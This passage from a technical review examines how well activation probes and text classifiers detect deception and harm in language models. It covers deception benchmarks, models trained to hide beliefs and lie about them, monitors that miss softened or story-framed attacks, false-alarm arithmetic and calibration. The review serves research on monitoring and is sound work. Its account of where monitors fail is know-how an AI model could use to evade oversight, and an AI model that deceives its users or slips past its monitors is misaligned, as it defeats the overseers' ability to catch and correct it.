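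The probe also flagged honest replies, fiction and harmless role-play. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about a software fault. The model answers truthfully, but the probe scores the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may respond when the model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. A probe they trained with instructions about overt lies scored the same answer as honest.

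Across ten deception datasets, an Apollo-style probe on the small model Gemma 2 9B had an average AUROC of 0.689. Scores ranged from 0.984 down to 0.374, which is worse than guessing because the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Shortcuts would produce this pattern of near-perfect scores on familiar data and poor scores elsewhere, but so would differences in the kind of deception each dataset contains.

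Natarajan and colleagues favour the second explanation. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts accounted for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. But the training labels record only which instruction the model received, so a probe that detected traces of the instruction rather than intent would also depend heavily on the instruction's wording.

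Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes on one kind of lie and tested them on others. The training examples came from a model instructed to deceive, while the new cases included models that hid what they knew from a user with harmful aims. With the most training data and all the sampled layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on the others. Once the probe could read hidden layers, more training examples usually made its results on new lies slightly worse. The researchers suggest that the extra examples fitted the probe more closely to one kind of lie, perhaps including the effect of the instruction itself.

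### Why known lies are scarce

A probe may score low on a deception benchmark because the labels are wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

Some apparent lies are learned responses or role-play. A model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a response to the name, with no aim of misleading her. In one test from the honesty benchmark MASK, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who assures the President that a facility is secure. It described the agent's posture and steady voice between the lines of dialogue, as a novelist would, so it may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

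A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

A model's written reasoning can help researchers label deception, since the model sometimes states its plan to deceive before it answers. But these labels mark deceptive answers as honest whenever the model doesn't state such a plan, so researchers can't tell whether a detector recognises deception or only written plans to deceive.

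Cooney and colleagues tried to build a better test by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version assumes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but when asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies left unflagged, so chance is 0.5. The Apollo method's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure was due to the threshold.

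The best detector on these models was a language model that read their written reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Its advantage is partly circular because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify the lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that any proof of a hidden belief is a form of lie detection, so such tests can only include lies that some method can already detect.

They also checked the labels of an existing dataset, in which a model counts as lying if it gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question that it otherwise gets right. An automated reviewer disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies by Llama-3.3-70B. Goyal and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.49 for the same model on this kind of lie. Bad labels probably lowered that figure but can't fully explain it. Even if every disputed lie were an honest answer, and every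 answer labelled honest were honest, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of

0.66 + ½ × 0.34 = 0.83.

### The case for deception probes

The probes did transfer from short statements of fact to scenarios such as insider trading, which they probably wouldn't have done if they detected only surface vocabulary. Cooney and colleagues also found that two kinds of activation probe performed better on more capable models, across 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Their own probe reads the model's activation as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?", and it kept a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the models trained to hide something.

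Probes may be most useful where a model writes no reasoning for a text monitor to read. On prompted lies by Llama-3.3-70B, the Apollo method had a balanced accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.53 for the language model that read the transcript. The probe had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers removed the instruction to lie from the transcript while the activations could still reflect it. Still, if future models plan deception without writing the plan down, text monitors will lose some of their best evidence.

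How good a probe has to be depends on the claim it is used to support. Cooney and colleagues distinguish between using lie detectors to help an auditor find misbehaviour and using them to support high-confidence statements about what a model believes, for example that it does not believe it has a certain goal. The first use requires only a signal that correlates with misbehaviour in practice, even if the signal does not track lying itself. They consider this use plausible and the second well out of reach. Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently test whether probes trained on simple lies work on strategic deception, but they do not claim that such probes will fail.

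### Can an activation hold more than the text?

A model computes its activations from the text it has read, so they contain no information that the text lacks. If O is everything the model has read and f is the model's fixed calculation, then an activation is A = f(O). An alarm rule h(A) is therefore also a rule about text, h(f(O)), and a text classifier could in principle apply it by repeating the model's calculation. This conflicts with part of the appeal of a deception probe, which is the idea that it can detect what a model keeps out of its text.

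In practice, text classifiers are far more limited. Suppose a user writes a harmful request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A model that can decode it may represent the request's meaning in its middle layers, where a small probe could read it, but a classifier that only counts words could not detect that meaning. A text classifier that could decode Base64 might detect it, but would have to repeat computation the monitored model had already done. Similarly, a text classifier could predict habits that a model acquired in training only by learning how that particular model behaves.

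Goyal and colleagues found that probes with access to one hidden layer needed less training data. With 100 training transcripts, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.92 on the kind of lie they were trained to detect. Probes without access to hidden layers had 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. But the text input was a simple summary of word counts and left out the instruction to lie, which the hidden layer may have reflected. Some of the advantage could therefore come from information that the text classifier never received.

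According to Gao, a good score on held-out data shows that a probe can extract information about the target, and a gain over a competitive text baseline shows that it extracts something the baseline misses. To claim that a probe needs less data or computing than the baseline, a team has to compare them at several data sizes or with equal resources. None of these results is evidence of privileged information.

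### A text baseline at the same moment

The text baseline should receive exactly the text that the model had processed when the probe took its reading. If the probe runs before the answer begins, that text includes the user's messages, the developer's instructions and any tool results, but not the answer. The probe may outperform a baseline given less text only because of what is missing, while a baseline given more text has an unfair advantage over the probe.

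A classifier based on word counts is a sensible first baseline because it takes almost no time to train. If it scores nearly as well as the probe, as in the robot study, some words in the data may give away the label, and the team should look for them before training anything else. The team can then try a trained text classifier and a prompted language model.

A probe that clearly beats all the baselines extracts useful information that they miss. That information could still be a subtle shortcut, and a better text classifier might find it too. A probe that doesn't beat them all may still be worth using if it takes less compute.

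### Hard negatives

Harmless controls that match the harmful versions in length and task can still be easy to tell apart from them. In the stove example, a harder control would say that the cat is at the vet tonight, so the hot surface can't burn her paws. This uses the vocabulary of the harmful versions without the harm. The truthful Boeing spokesperson is a similar control for deception, because the setting suggests a lie but the answer is honest.

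A team also needs harmful cases without the usual signs, such as the implied versions in the robot study. In the invented data about locks, the shed example shows that the probe raises false alarms on the topic, but only the grandmother example shows that it misses harm elsewhere. Adding such cases to the training data can also fix the probe. If the data contain equal numbers of all four combinations of topic and intent, the topic no longer predicts the label and its weight falls to zero.

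Passing this test rules out only the shortcuts that the people who wrote the cases thought of. A probe that doesn't respond to mentions of locks or burnt paws might still respond to the word "please".

### Held-out topics and sources

A random split puts similar messages in both the training and the test data. To find out whether a probe depends on a topic, the team has to leave that whole topic out of training. Karne and Balaji did this with their kitchen tasks, but the bag-of-words classifier still had an AUROC of 0.97 on implied harm. One language model had written the reasons for all the tasks, so patterns in its writing could carry over from one task to the next.

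The test data should therefore also come from a different source, such as another writer, product or dataset. Changing one thing at a time is best, because if the score falls after several changes, the team cannot tell which one caused it. The team should also check the labels by hand, because two sources may define the target differently.

Good results on several new sources are strong evidence against a shortcut found only in the training data, but they don't rule out one that all the sources share. For example, if every deception dataset uses instructions to make a model lie, a probe that detects those instructions could do well on all of the datasets and still miss a model that lies without being instructed to.

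### Text that the model wrote itself

Apollo's method trains its probe on off-policy data, meaning that someone else wrote the replies and the monitored model only processed them as if they were its own. Examples with either label contain the same inserted words, so the probe can't tell the labels apart by how unfamiliar the words are. But the probe isn't trained on activations from the model writing its own replies, which are the activations it has to classify in deployment.

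A team can test for this problem by having the monitored model write its own replies, labeling them, and scoring them with the probe. The ten test datasets used by Natarajan and colleagues contain such replies, so the mixed results on them are more relevant to deployment than any score on inserted facts. The kinds of deception also changed, however, so a team can't tell from those results how much of the difficulty came from off-policy training. A cleaner comparison would keep the prompts and target the same and vary only whether the replies were inserted or written by the model.

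A pass shows that the probe works on text this model produces under the tested prompts, but not that it detects lies that arise for other reasons. Cooney and colleagues trained their follow-up probe on replies the model itself had written, and the probe still did much worse on models trained to conceal something than on prompted ones.

### Random-label controls

A linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit 500 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so a perfect score on training data is meaningless. To check the held-out score, a team can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, settings and random starting points. The AUROC on held-out data should then be close to 0.5. A much higher AUROC suggests a fault in the procedure, such as using test results to choose the layer.

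Trying many probes and keeping the best can produce a good score by luck. On a test set of 25 honest and 25 deceptive replies, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about

√(51 / (12 × 25 × 25)) ≈ 0.08.

The best of 16 independent useless probes would typically reach about 0.65 by chance. To check whether their best probe was just lucky, Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of 16 probes on one half of each dataset and tested all of them on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

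A variant of the control assigns a random label to each topic instead of each message. If the probe predicts these labels on new messages about the same topics, it can distinguish the topics, and doing so would raise its score on a random split. Passing the ordinary version shows that the real labels matter and that luck is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut. The lock probe would pass easily, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to locks as well as their link to harm.

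### Changing the activation

The last test asks whether the monitored model uses what the probe reads. The team changes the activation along the probe's direction while the model is running and watches what the model does next. To remove the direction altogether, the software computes

x′ = x − ((x·w) / (w·w)) w.

If this change makes the model lie less often, but changes of the same size in random directions do not, then the model probably uses something along the direction w.

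Removing the probe's direction from an activation may remove something other than the target. In the invented data, a harmful request about locks has the activation (3, 1), the same as the probe's weights. The formula turns this activation into (0, 0), which removes the topic as well as the intent. The model might then stop helping with the burglary because it no longer represents the subject as locks. A large change can also disrupt the model in general, so the team should check that it still handles ordinary requests.

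A probe can fail this test and still be a good monitor. Smith and colleagues note that a model could have an internal feature that accompanies deception without helping to cause it. Removing the feature would not change the model's behaviour, but a probe could still use it to detect deception as long as the two kept occurring together.

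## How accurate must a signal be when harm is rare?

Suppose that 100 of every million exchanges with a chatbot are harmful, and that a monitor flags 80% of them and 1% of the harmless exchanges. The monitor raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

The share of alarms that are correct is the monitor's precision. It depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate π, which is the share of all exchanges that are harmful:

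precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The table keeps the base rate and the detection rate of the example and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.38% | 80 | 3,800 | 2.1% |
| 0.05% | 80 | 500 | 13.8% |
| 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Two of these rates were measured on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier safeguards refused 0.38% of it, which made them less practical to deploy, and that the newer ones refuse 0.05%. Both rates are for complete systems rather than a probe alone, and they include any correct refusals.

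Catching more of the harmful exchanges would barely improve precision here. If the monitor in the first row caught all 100, its precision would rise only to 1.0%. The base rate, which a team seldom knows, matters far more. With 1,000 harmful exchanges per million instead of 100, the same monitor's precision would be about 7%.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC does not depend on the base rate. It is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. The part of the curve below a false-alarm rate of 1% takes up a hundredth of the width, so it contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. When most traffic is harmless, a monitor may be usable only at false-alarm rates in that range.

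A monitor with a higher AUROC can detect less harm at low false-alarm rates, as two invented monitors show. Monitor A scores 1% of harmless exchanges above every harmful one, and scores every harmful exchange above the remaining harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.99, but it detects nothing at any false-alarm rate below 1%. Monitor B scores 80% of harmful exchanges above every harmless one and ranks the other 20% randomly among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, but it detects 80% of harmful exchanges with no false alarms.

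In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues deal with this by putting the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale and measuring the area under the detection curve between 0.1% and 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. On this measure, monitor A scores 0.50 and monitor B scores 0.80, where a perfect monitor would score 1. The researchers prefer it to the detection rate at a single false-alarm rate because they consider that too noisy. In the tests that He and colleagues ran on their segment-based probes, the log-scale area closely tracked the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

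Real monitors can also rank differently by AUROC than by the share of harmful requests they detect at a low false-positive rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared monitors on 647 harmful requests with indirect wording. A linear probe on Gemma-4-31B had an AUROC of 0.91, and the text classifier gpt-oss-safeguard had 0.86. When each threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts, the probe detected 43% of the harmful requests and the text classifier detected 59%.

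Gao found that training can also lower a monitor's AUROC while improving its results at a chosen threshold. A refusal monitor trained to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10% had a lower AUROC than the original (0.918 against 0.934). At the threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. But Gao tried this after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at 5% false alarms cut detection from 72% to 57%, so these results are weak evidence that the training method works.

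A monitor's decisions can change a lot even when its AUROC barely does. For one monitor in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), rewording the requests lowered the AUROC of each component by at most 0.03. But of the requests it flagged in plain wording, the monitor flagged only 11% after they were reworded as attempts at persuasion. Their scores had fallen below the threshold for flagging but still mostly exceeded those of harmless requests.

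### Requests that the model would answer

The detection rate in the opening example covers all harmful requests, including many that would cause no harm because the model would refuse them. Karne measured detection separately on the requests that the model answers.

Each of the 647 requests had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same intent. In eight tries at each version, Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. For 86% of the requests that it refused when blunt but answered in a softer wording, two automatic graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

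The linear probe detected 67% of the indirect versions that the model refused and only 21% of those it answered. If the 100 harmful exchanges in the opening example resembled the indirect versions, the model would answer about 53 of them. The probe would flag 11 of those 53, along with about 10,000 harmless exchanges.

Text classifiers share this weakness. Four of them detected between 4% and 55% of the answered requests, and each detected a larger share of the refused ones. But Karne's explanation suggests that probes are especially vulnerable. As the wording softens, the model's internal signal of harm weakens, so a probe that relies on this signal misses the same requests that the model fails to refuse. Lowering the threshold did not remove the gap. A threshold on this signal low enough to flag 10% of harmless prompts still missed half of the answered indirect requests, compared with 14%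 of the refused ones.

Counting a request as answered if at least one of eight tries succeeds overstates how often a single exchange would do harm, but it is a reasonable measure when a user can try again.

### From one step to a whole task

False-alarm rates also depend on the unit being counted. A monitor may score an agent before every action, but a reviewer who receives an alarm has to look at the whole task. The task is then the alarm unit, meaning the unit that a reviewer checks in response to one alarm.

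As with the windows of a long document, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. For n independent harmless steps, each with a false-alarm rate of p, it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% per step, the rate is 22.6% for a five-step task, 40.1% for ten steps and 64.2% for twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the team would need a rate of about 0.5% per step.

Real steps are seldom independent. If the same feature of the task raises the score at every step, all the false alarms may fall in the same few tasks, and the rate per task stays at p. At the other extreme, no two alarms share a task, and the rate is np, up to a maximum of 100%. Gao points out that a team cannot tell from the rate per step where the rate per task lies between these limits. Collecting more steps does not help, so the team has to group the steps into tasks and count the tasks with an alarm.

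Detection also compounds across steps. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching a leak at each of ten independent steps has an 89% chance of catching it at least once. A low detection rate per step can therefore be acceptable if the harm shows at many steps and an early enough alarm can still prevent it.

*ConfGuard* (2026) describes the same problem in a monitor that reads no activations and was built for agents that plan machine maintenance. Thresholds set on separate time windows missed their false-alarm target. When thresholds were set on whole machine histories, and the machines used for calibration resembled those in deployment, the monitor wrongly escalated an average of 2.1% to 3.4% of a healthy machine's windows, below the limit of 5%.

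### How many harmless cases does a threshold need?

To choose a threshold for a given false-alarm limit, a team needs harmless cases that it did not use for training. With too few of these cases, the team cannot check a low limit. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives no detection rate at 1% false alarms for test sets with fewer than 100 harmless cases, because one false alarm in such a set puts the rate above 1%.

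The minimum follows from a short calculation. Suppose the team scores m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. Let α be the false-alarm limit. The threshold is too low if more than a share α of all harmless cases would score above it. For that to happen, all m cases in the sample must have missed the top share α of scores. Each misses it with a probability of 1 − α, so all of them miss it with a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. If the team accepts a risk δ of this error, it needs

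(1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, or m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05.

| False-alarm limit | Smallest number of harmless cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

For a small limit α, the number of cases required is close to 3/α. A limit of 0.008%, the rate that made half the alarms correct in the opening example, would require about 37,000 cases.

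A team that collects only one of these minimum sample sizes has to set its threshold at the highest harmless score in the sample. A single harmless case with an unusually high score can then push the threshold above the scores of most harmful cases. A larger sample allows a lower threshold at the same confidence. For a limit of 5%, Gao's method uses the highest score among 69 harmless cases, the second highest among 100, or the twelfth highest among 372.

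Small differences between low rates are just as hard to establish. The safeguards that preceded those of Cunningham and colleagues raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. An increase of that size would mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations.

The cases have to be independent, so a thousand steps from ten tasks count as only ten cases. They also have to come from the same distribution as the traffic the monitor will run on. Karne's thresholds, set to flag 1% of one pool of harmless chats, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. More cases from the first pool would not have fixed that. Traffic can also change after launch.

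### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao, of Alibaba Cloud, applied these requirements to monitors in four settings discussed earlier: high-stakes messages, refusals by Llama-3.2-3B, obedience to planted instructions in AgentDojo, and failed browser tasks. The last two use agents built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The browser tasks come from ST-WebAgentBench, where the agent operates customer-management software.

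Gao compared a text baseline, a probe and both together in each setting. For the high-stakes messages, the text baseline used only the words. In the other settings, it also used three forecasts by a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Gao set the thresholds on separate harmless cases, for limits of 5% and 10% at 95% confidence, before applying them to the test data. All figures except the AUROC are percentages.

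| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detection, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detection, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | Text | 0.940 | 0.3 | 37.8 | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 64.6 |
| | Both | 0.957 | 0.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 | 74.2 |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.8 | 74.1 |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8 | 71.9 | 8.7 | 77.8 |
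| | Both | 0.935 | 2.4 | 71.9 | 9.1 | 78.2 |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| | Both | 0.799 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| Browser tasks | Text | 0.850 | – | – | – | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |
| | Both | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

Activations helped most on the high-stakes messages at the 5% limit. Adding them to the text baseline raised detection by 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 43. At the 10% limit, the gain was 8 points and could have been due to chance. On refusals, the gain was 11 points at the 5% limit and 4 points at the 10% limit, and both are unlikely to be due to chance.

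No monitor reached 80% detection, the minimum Gao had set for all four settings. The high-stakes monitors raised far fewer false alarms than their limits allowed, partly because having only 69 calibration cases forced a high threshold. A larger calibration sample might therefore have improved their detection.

AgentDojo gave the worst results. Gao counted alarms per security case, which the agent attempted up to ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt raised an alarm, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. At the 5% limit, the probe in the table and the text baseline each detected two of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Another probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had the AUROC of 0.92 but detected none. This is partly because the AUROC compares single attempts, while the limit applies to whole cases. Detecting none of 38 cases is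 also compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%.

At the 10% limit, the probe in the table raised false alarms on 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt, or 18.7%. The calibration set of 100 cases was large enough. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a false alarm rate this high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets contained different user tasks, and the threshold chosen on the calibration tasks evidently did not work for the test tasks.

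Overall rates also did not show which tasks triggered the alarms. At the 5% limit, all the correct detections and both of the text baseline's false alarms came from tasks that use the messaging service Slack. The baseline's false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

The detection rate also depended heavily on the number of attempts per case. When Gao recalculated the AgentDojo results with only the first attempt at each case, the text baseline's detection rate at the 5% limit rose from 5% to 36%. Using each of the ten attempts in turn gave rates from 5% to 94% at the 10% limit. Each calculation included so few unsafe cases that none of these rates is a reliable estimate for a real agent.

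The browser monitors had no threshold because Gao had only 23 independent harmless templates for calibration. Limiting the false-alarm rate to 10% would have required 29, and limiting it to 5% would have required 59. A monitor without a threshold raises no alarms, and Gao rightly does not report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

The audit has one author, Gao, who acknowledges most of its limits. The two agent experiments cover one small model, read at one layer, with one kind of attack in AgentDojo and one application in the browser. Both fell short of the minimum number of test cases that Gao had set in advance (38 unsafe cases instead of 40, and 28 harmless templates instead of 29). The high-stakes and refusal analyses are retrospective, because Gao had already seen results on those benchmarks. The four settings are not a random sample of monitoring tasks, so they cannot show how often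 probes fail as alarms. They do show that a probe with a respectable AUROC can fail because there are too few calibration cases, because high-scoring harmless and harmful cases overlap too much, or because the threshold does not transfer.

### Eight things to fix in advance

Gao proposes that anyone claiming a monitor works should first specify eight things. The right-hand column of the table shows them for the agent that might leak an access key.

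| What to fix | Meaning | A possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event or property that the alarm stands for | The agent sends the key outside the company |
| Observability | The text and records available to a monitor without activations | Everything the agent has read and written so far |
| Identity | Related cases that must stay together in the training, calibration or test set | All runs of one task on one project |
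| Timing | When the monitor takes its reading | Before every network command |
| Unit | The thing on which one alarm is paid for | The whole task |
| Comparator | The text baseline, with its data and compute | A trained classifier and a prompted language model |
| Calibration | The harmless cases and the rule that set the threshold | The highest score among 300 harmless tasks |
| Cost | Delay, memory, review time and losses from wrong interventions | Staff time per alarm and the damage from a half-finished job |

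Changing any of these changes the claim. If the team took the reading after the network command instead of before it, the detection rate might rise because the upload would already be visible in the text, but the alarm would come too late to stop the upload.

Overlap between training and test data is easy to miss in published datasets. Of the 969 distinct requests in the refusal benchmark's official test set, 207 also appear in its training set. Gao checked the other 762 separately, and the probe still outperformed the text baseline.

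Gao ranks the claim that a monitor is valid as an alarm above the two claims already described, that a probe extracts information about the target and that it adds to a competitive text baseline. To be valid as an alarm, a monitor must also meet its false-alarm limit and a minimum detection rate, on enough cases and at a threshold fixed beforehand. The high-stakes and refusal monitors reached the middle of these three levels, and the AgentDojo and browser monitors stayed at the lowest.

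### How costs set the threshold

A false-alarm limit is one way to choose a threshold. The other is to put a price on each kind of error and minimise the total. Kramár and colleagues did this for their Gemini probes, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Their published totals match the following calculation, in which each error rate is an average over the test sets of that kind:

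weighted error = (50 × ordinary false alarms + 5 × misses + 2 × hard-negative false alarms) / 57.

For the selected rolling-means probe, the averages are about 0.97%, 16.5% and 9.1%. Their weighted average is (48.3 + 82.7 + 18.2) / 57 = 2.62%, which differs from the published 2.64% only by rounding.

Leaving hard negatives aside, the weights mean that one extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic is justified only if detection rises by at least ten points. The researchers explain that attacks are rare (the paper says "true negatives", evidently a slip) and that they want to flag almost no ordinary prompts. They accept occasional alarms on hard negatives.

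It may look as if Google considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack, but the weights apply to rates, not to single cases. If C_F is the cost of one false alarm and C_M that of one miss, the expected cost per exchange is

C_F(1 − π)f + C_Mπ(1 − d).

For the false-alarm rate to weigh ten times as much as the miss rate, C_F(1 − π) must be ten times C_Mπ, so

C_M / C_F = (1 − π) / 10π.

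Google's weights count one percentage point of false alarms as heavily as ten points of detection. With 100 attacks per million exchanges, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 alarms and ten points of detection is ten attacks, so one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. With 1,000 attacks per million, it counts as much as only about 100. A team that copies these weights therefore also accepts a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms that depends on its own base rate of attacks.

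The weights have a large effect. Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, found that the probes missed far too many attacks, and changed the weight to 5. The table compares the selected design under both weights.

| Error rate (%) | Misses weighted 5 | Misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 1.23 | 0.37 |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71 | 2.01 |
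| Short attacks missed | 8.58 | 16.71 |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03 | 9.96 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25 | 39.38 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46 | 69.61 |

Changing the weight on misses even changed which monitor looked best. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a yes-or-no verdict with no threshold to adjust, so its decisions were the same under both weightings. With misses weighted 1, the selected probe had the lower weighted error, at 0.88% compared with 1.32% for Flash. With misses weighted 5, Flash had the lower error, at 2.04% compared with 2.64% for the probe.

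## What does it cost to read a signal while the model is serving users?

Comparing Google's selected probe with prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash by error alone leaves out the cost of running them. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running their probes costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model check, counting only the extra computation. Probes also add delay for the user, require moving and holding large arrays of numbers, and take engineers' time. Even a probe that needs almost no arithmetic can slow a server down if the software reads the activations inefficiently.

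### The arithmetic

A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. If the model has L layers and each activation has d numbers, probing every layer takes 2 × L × d operations per token.

Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, as 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations. They compare it with about 8 billion operations for one token in Gemma 3 4B, a small model that could serve as a separate classifier. However, the layer count and width in their example are wrong. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, a post on Google's developer blog, prints the larger model's architecture with 62 layers and a width of 5,376. A copy of the configuration file on the model's Hugging Face page has the same two numbers. The corrected figure is

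2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624 operations per token.

The figure of 8 billion operations is better supported. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists about 3.9 billion parameters for the text part of the 4B model, which gives 7.8 billion operations. The conclusion still holds after the correction, since the classifier takes about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe, instead of 21,000 times.

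The monitored model needs about 51 billion operations per token, so the probe adds 0.0013%. A thousand such probes would add 1.3%. The probe's true share is smaller, because the estimates for the two language models leave out attention to earlier tokens, which takes more computation as the text gets longer.

Sparse-autoencoder features take more computation to read. Computing 16,000 of them at one layer of a model this wide takes about 172 million operations per token, roughly 260 times as many as the linear probe uses for all 62 layers. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) avoids most of this computation by computing only the few features that a monitor uses. Its monitors are small logic circuits, with rules such as "feature A was active somewhere in the text and feature B was not". On 24 tasks with Gemma 2 9B, the circuits used 3.8 features on average and classified 80.5% of cases correctly,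 compared with 81.7% for probes on 16,000 features. The best probe on raw activations was more accurate than the circuits, but people can't read its rule.

### Updating an attention probe one token at a time

The running update described earlier stores only an attention probe's weighted average so far, A, and the sum of the weights, Z. The probe therefore reads each token once, which takes 1,000 readings for a 1,000-token answer. Rereading the answer so far after each new token would take about 500,000.

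Suppose each token has weight e^s, and two harmless tokens each have s = 0 and a harm score of v = −2. Their weighted average is A = −2 and their total weight is Z = 2. A harmful token then arrives with s = 2 and v = +4. Its weight is e² ≈ 7.39, so its share of the new total is 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.787. The average moves that fraction of the way from −2 to +4, to −2 + 0.787 × 6 = 2.72. Averaging all three tokens from scratch gives the same number.

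The software has to store the logarithm of Z instead of Z, because e^s is too large for an ordinary 32-bit number once s reaches about 89. Kramár and colleagues give the update in that form. A probe with 10 attention heads stores 20 numbers, however long the text is. The rolling-means probe in their paper also stores the values for the last 10 tokens and the highest window score so far. The method doesn't work for probes that stack several layers of attention.

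### Retraining the last layer

A third option, between a probe and a separate classifier, is to retrain a small part of the monitored model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Cunningham and colleagues copied the last layer of a large Claude 3 model and trained the copy to classify prompts. The copy takes its input from the original model's earlier layers, which process the prompt as usual. The original last layer still produces the answers users receive, so retraining the copy can't change those answers.

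The researchers trained all the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. They tested them on dangerous questions disguised in new ways and on attacks that had succeeded in an earlier exercise. The table shows the extra computation as a percentage of what the monitored model uses. The figures for the retrained layer and for the two probes that use the least computation are illustrative, because the real figures depend on confidential details of the model.

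| Monitor | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier (0.6%) |
| Probe, moving average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

The retrained layer offers the best tradeoff here for a team that can accept about 4% overhead. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. Neither did the added question, which had 30 times the overhead of the moving-average probe. Tillman and Mossing found such questions most useful when training examples were scarce, and Anthropic had plenty.

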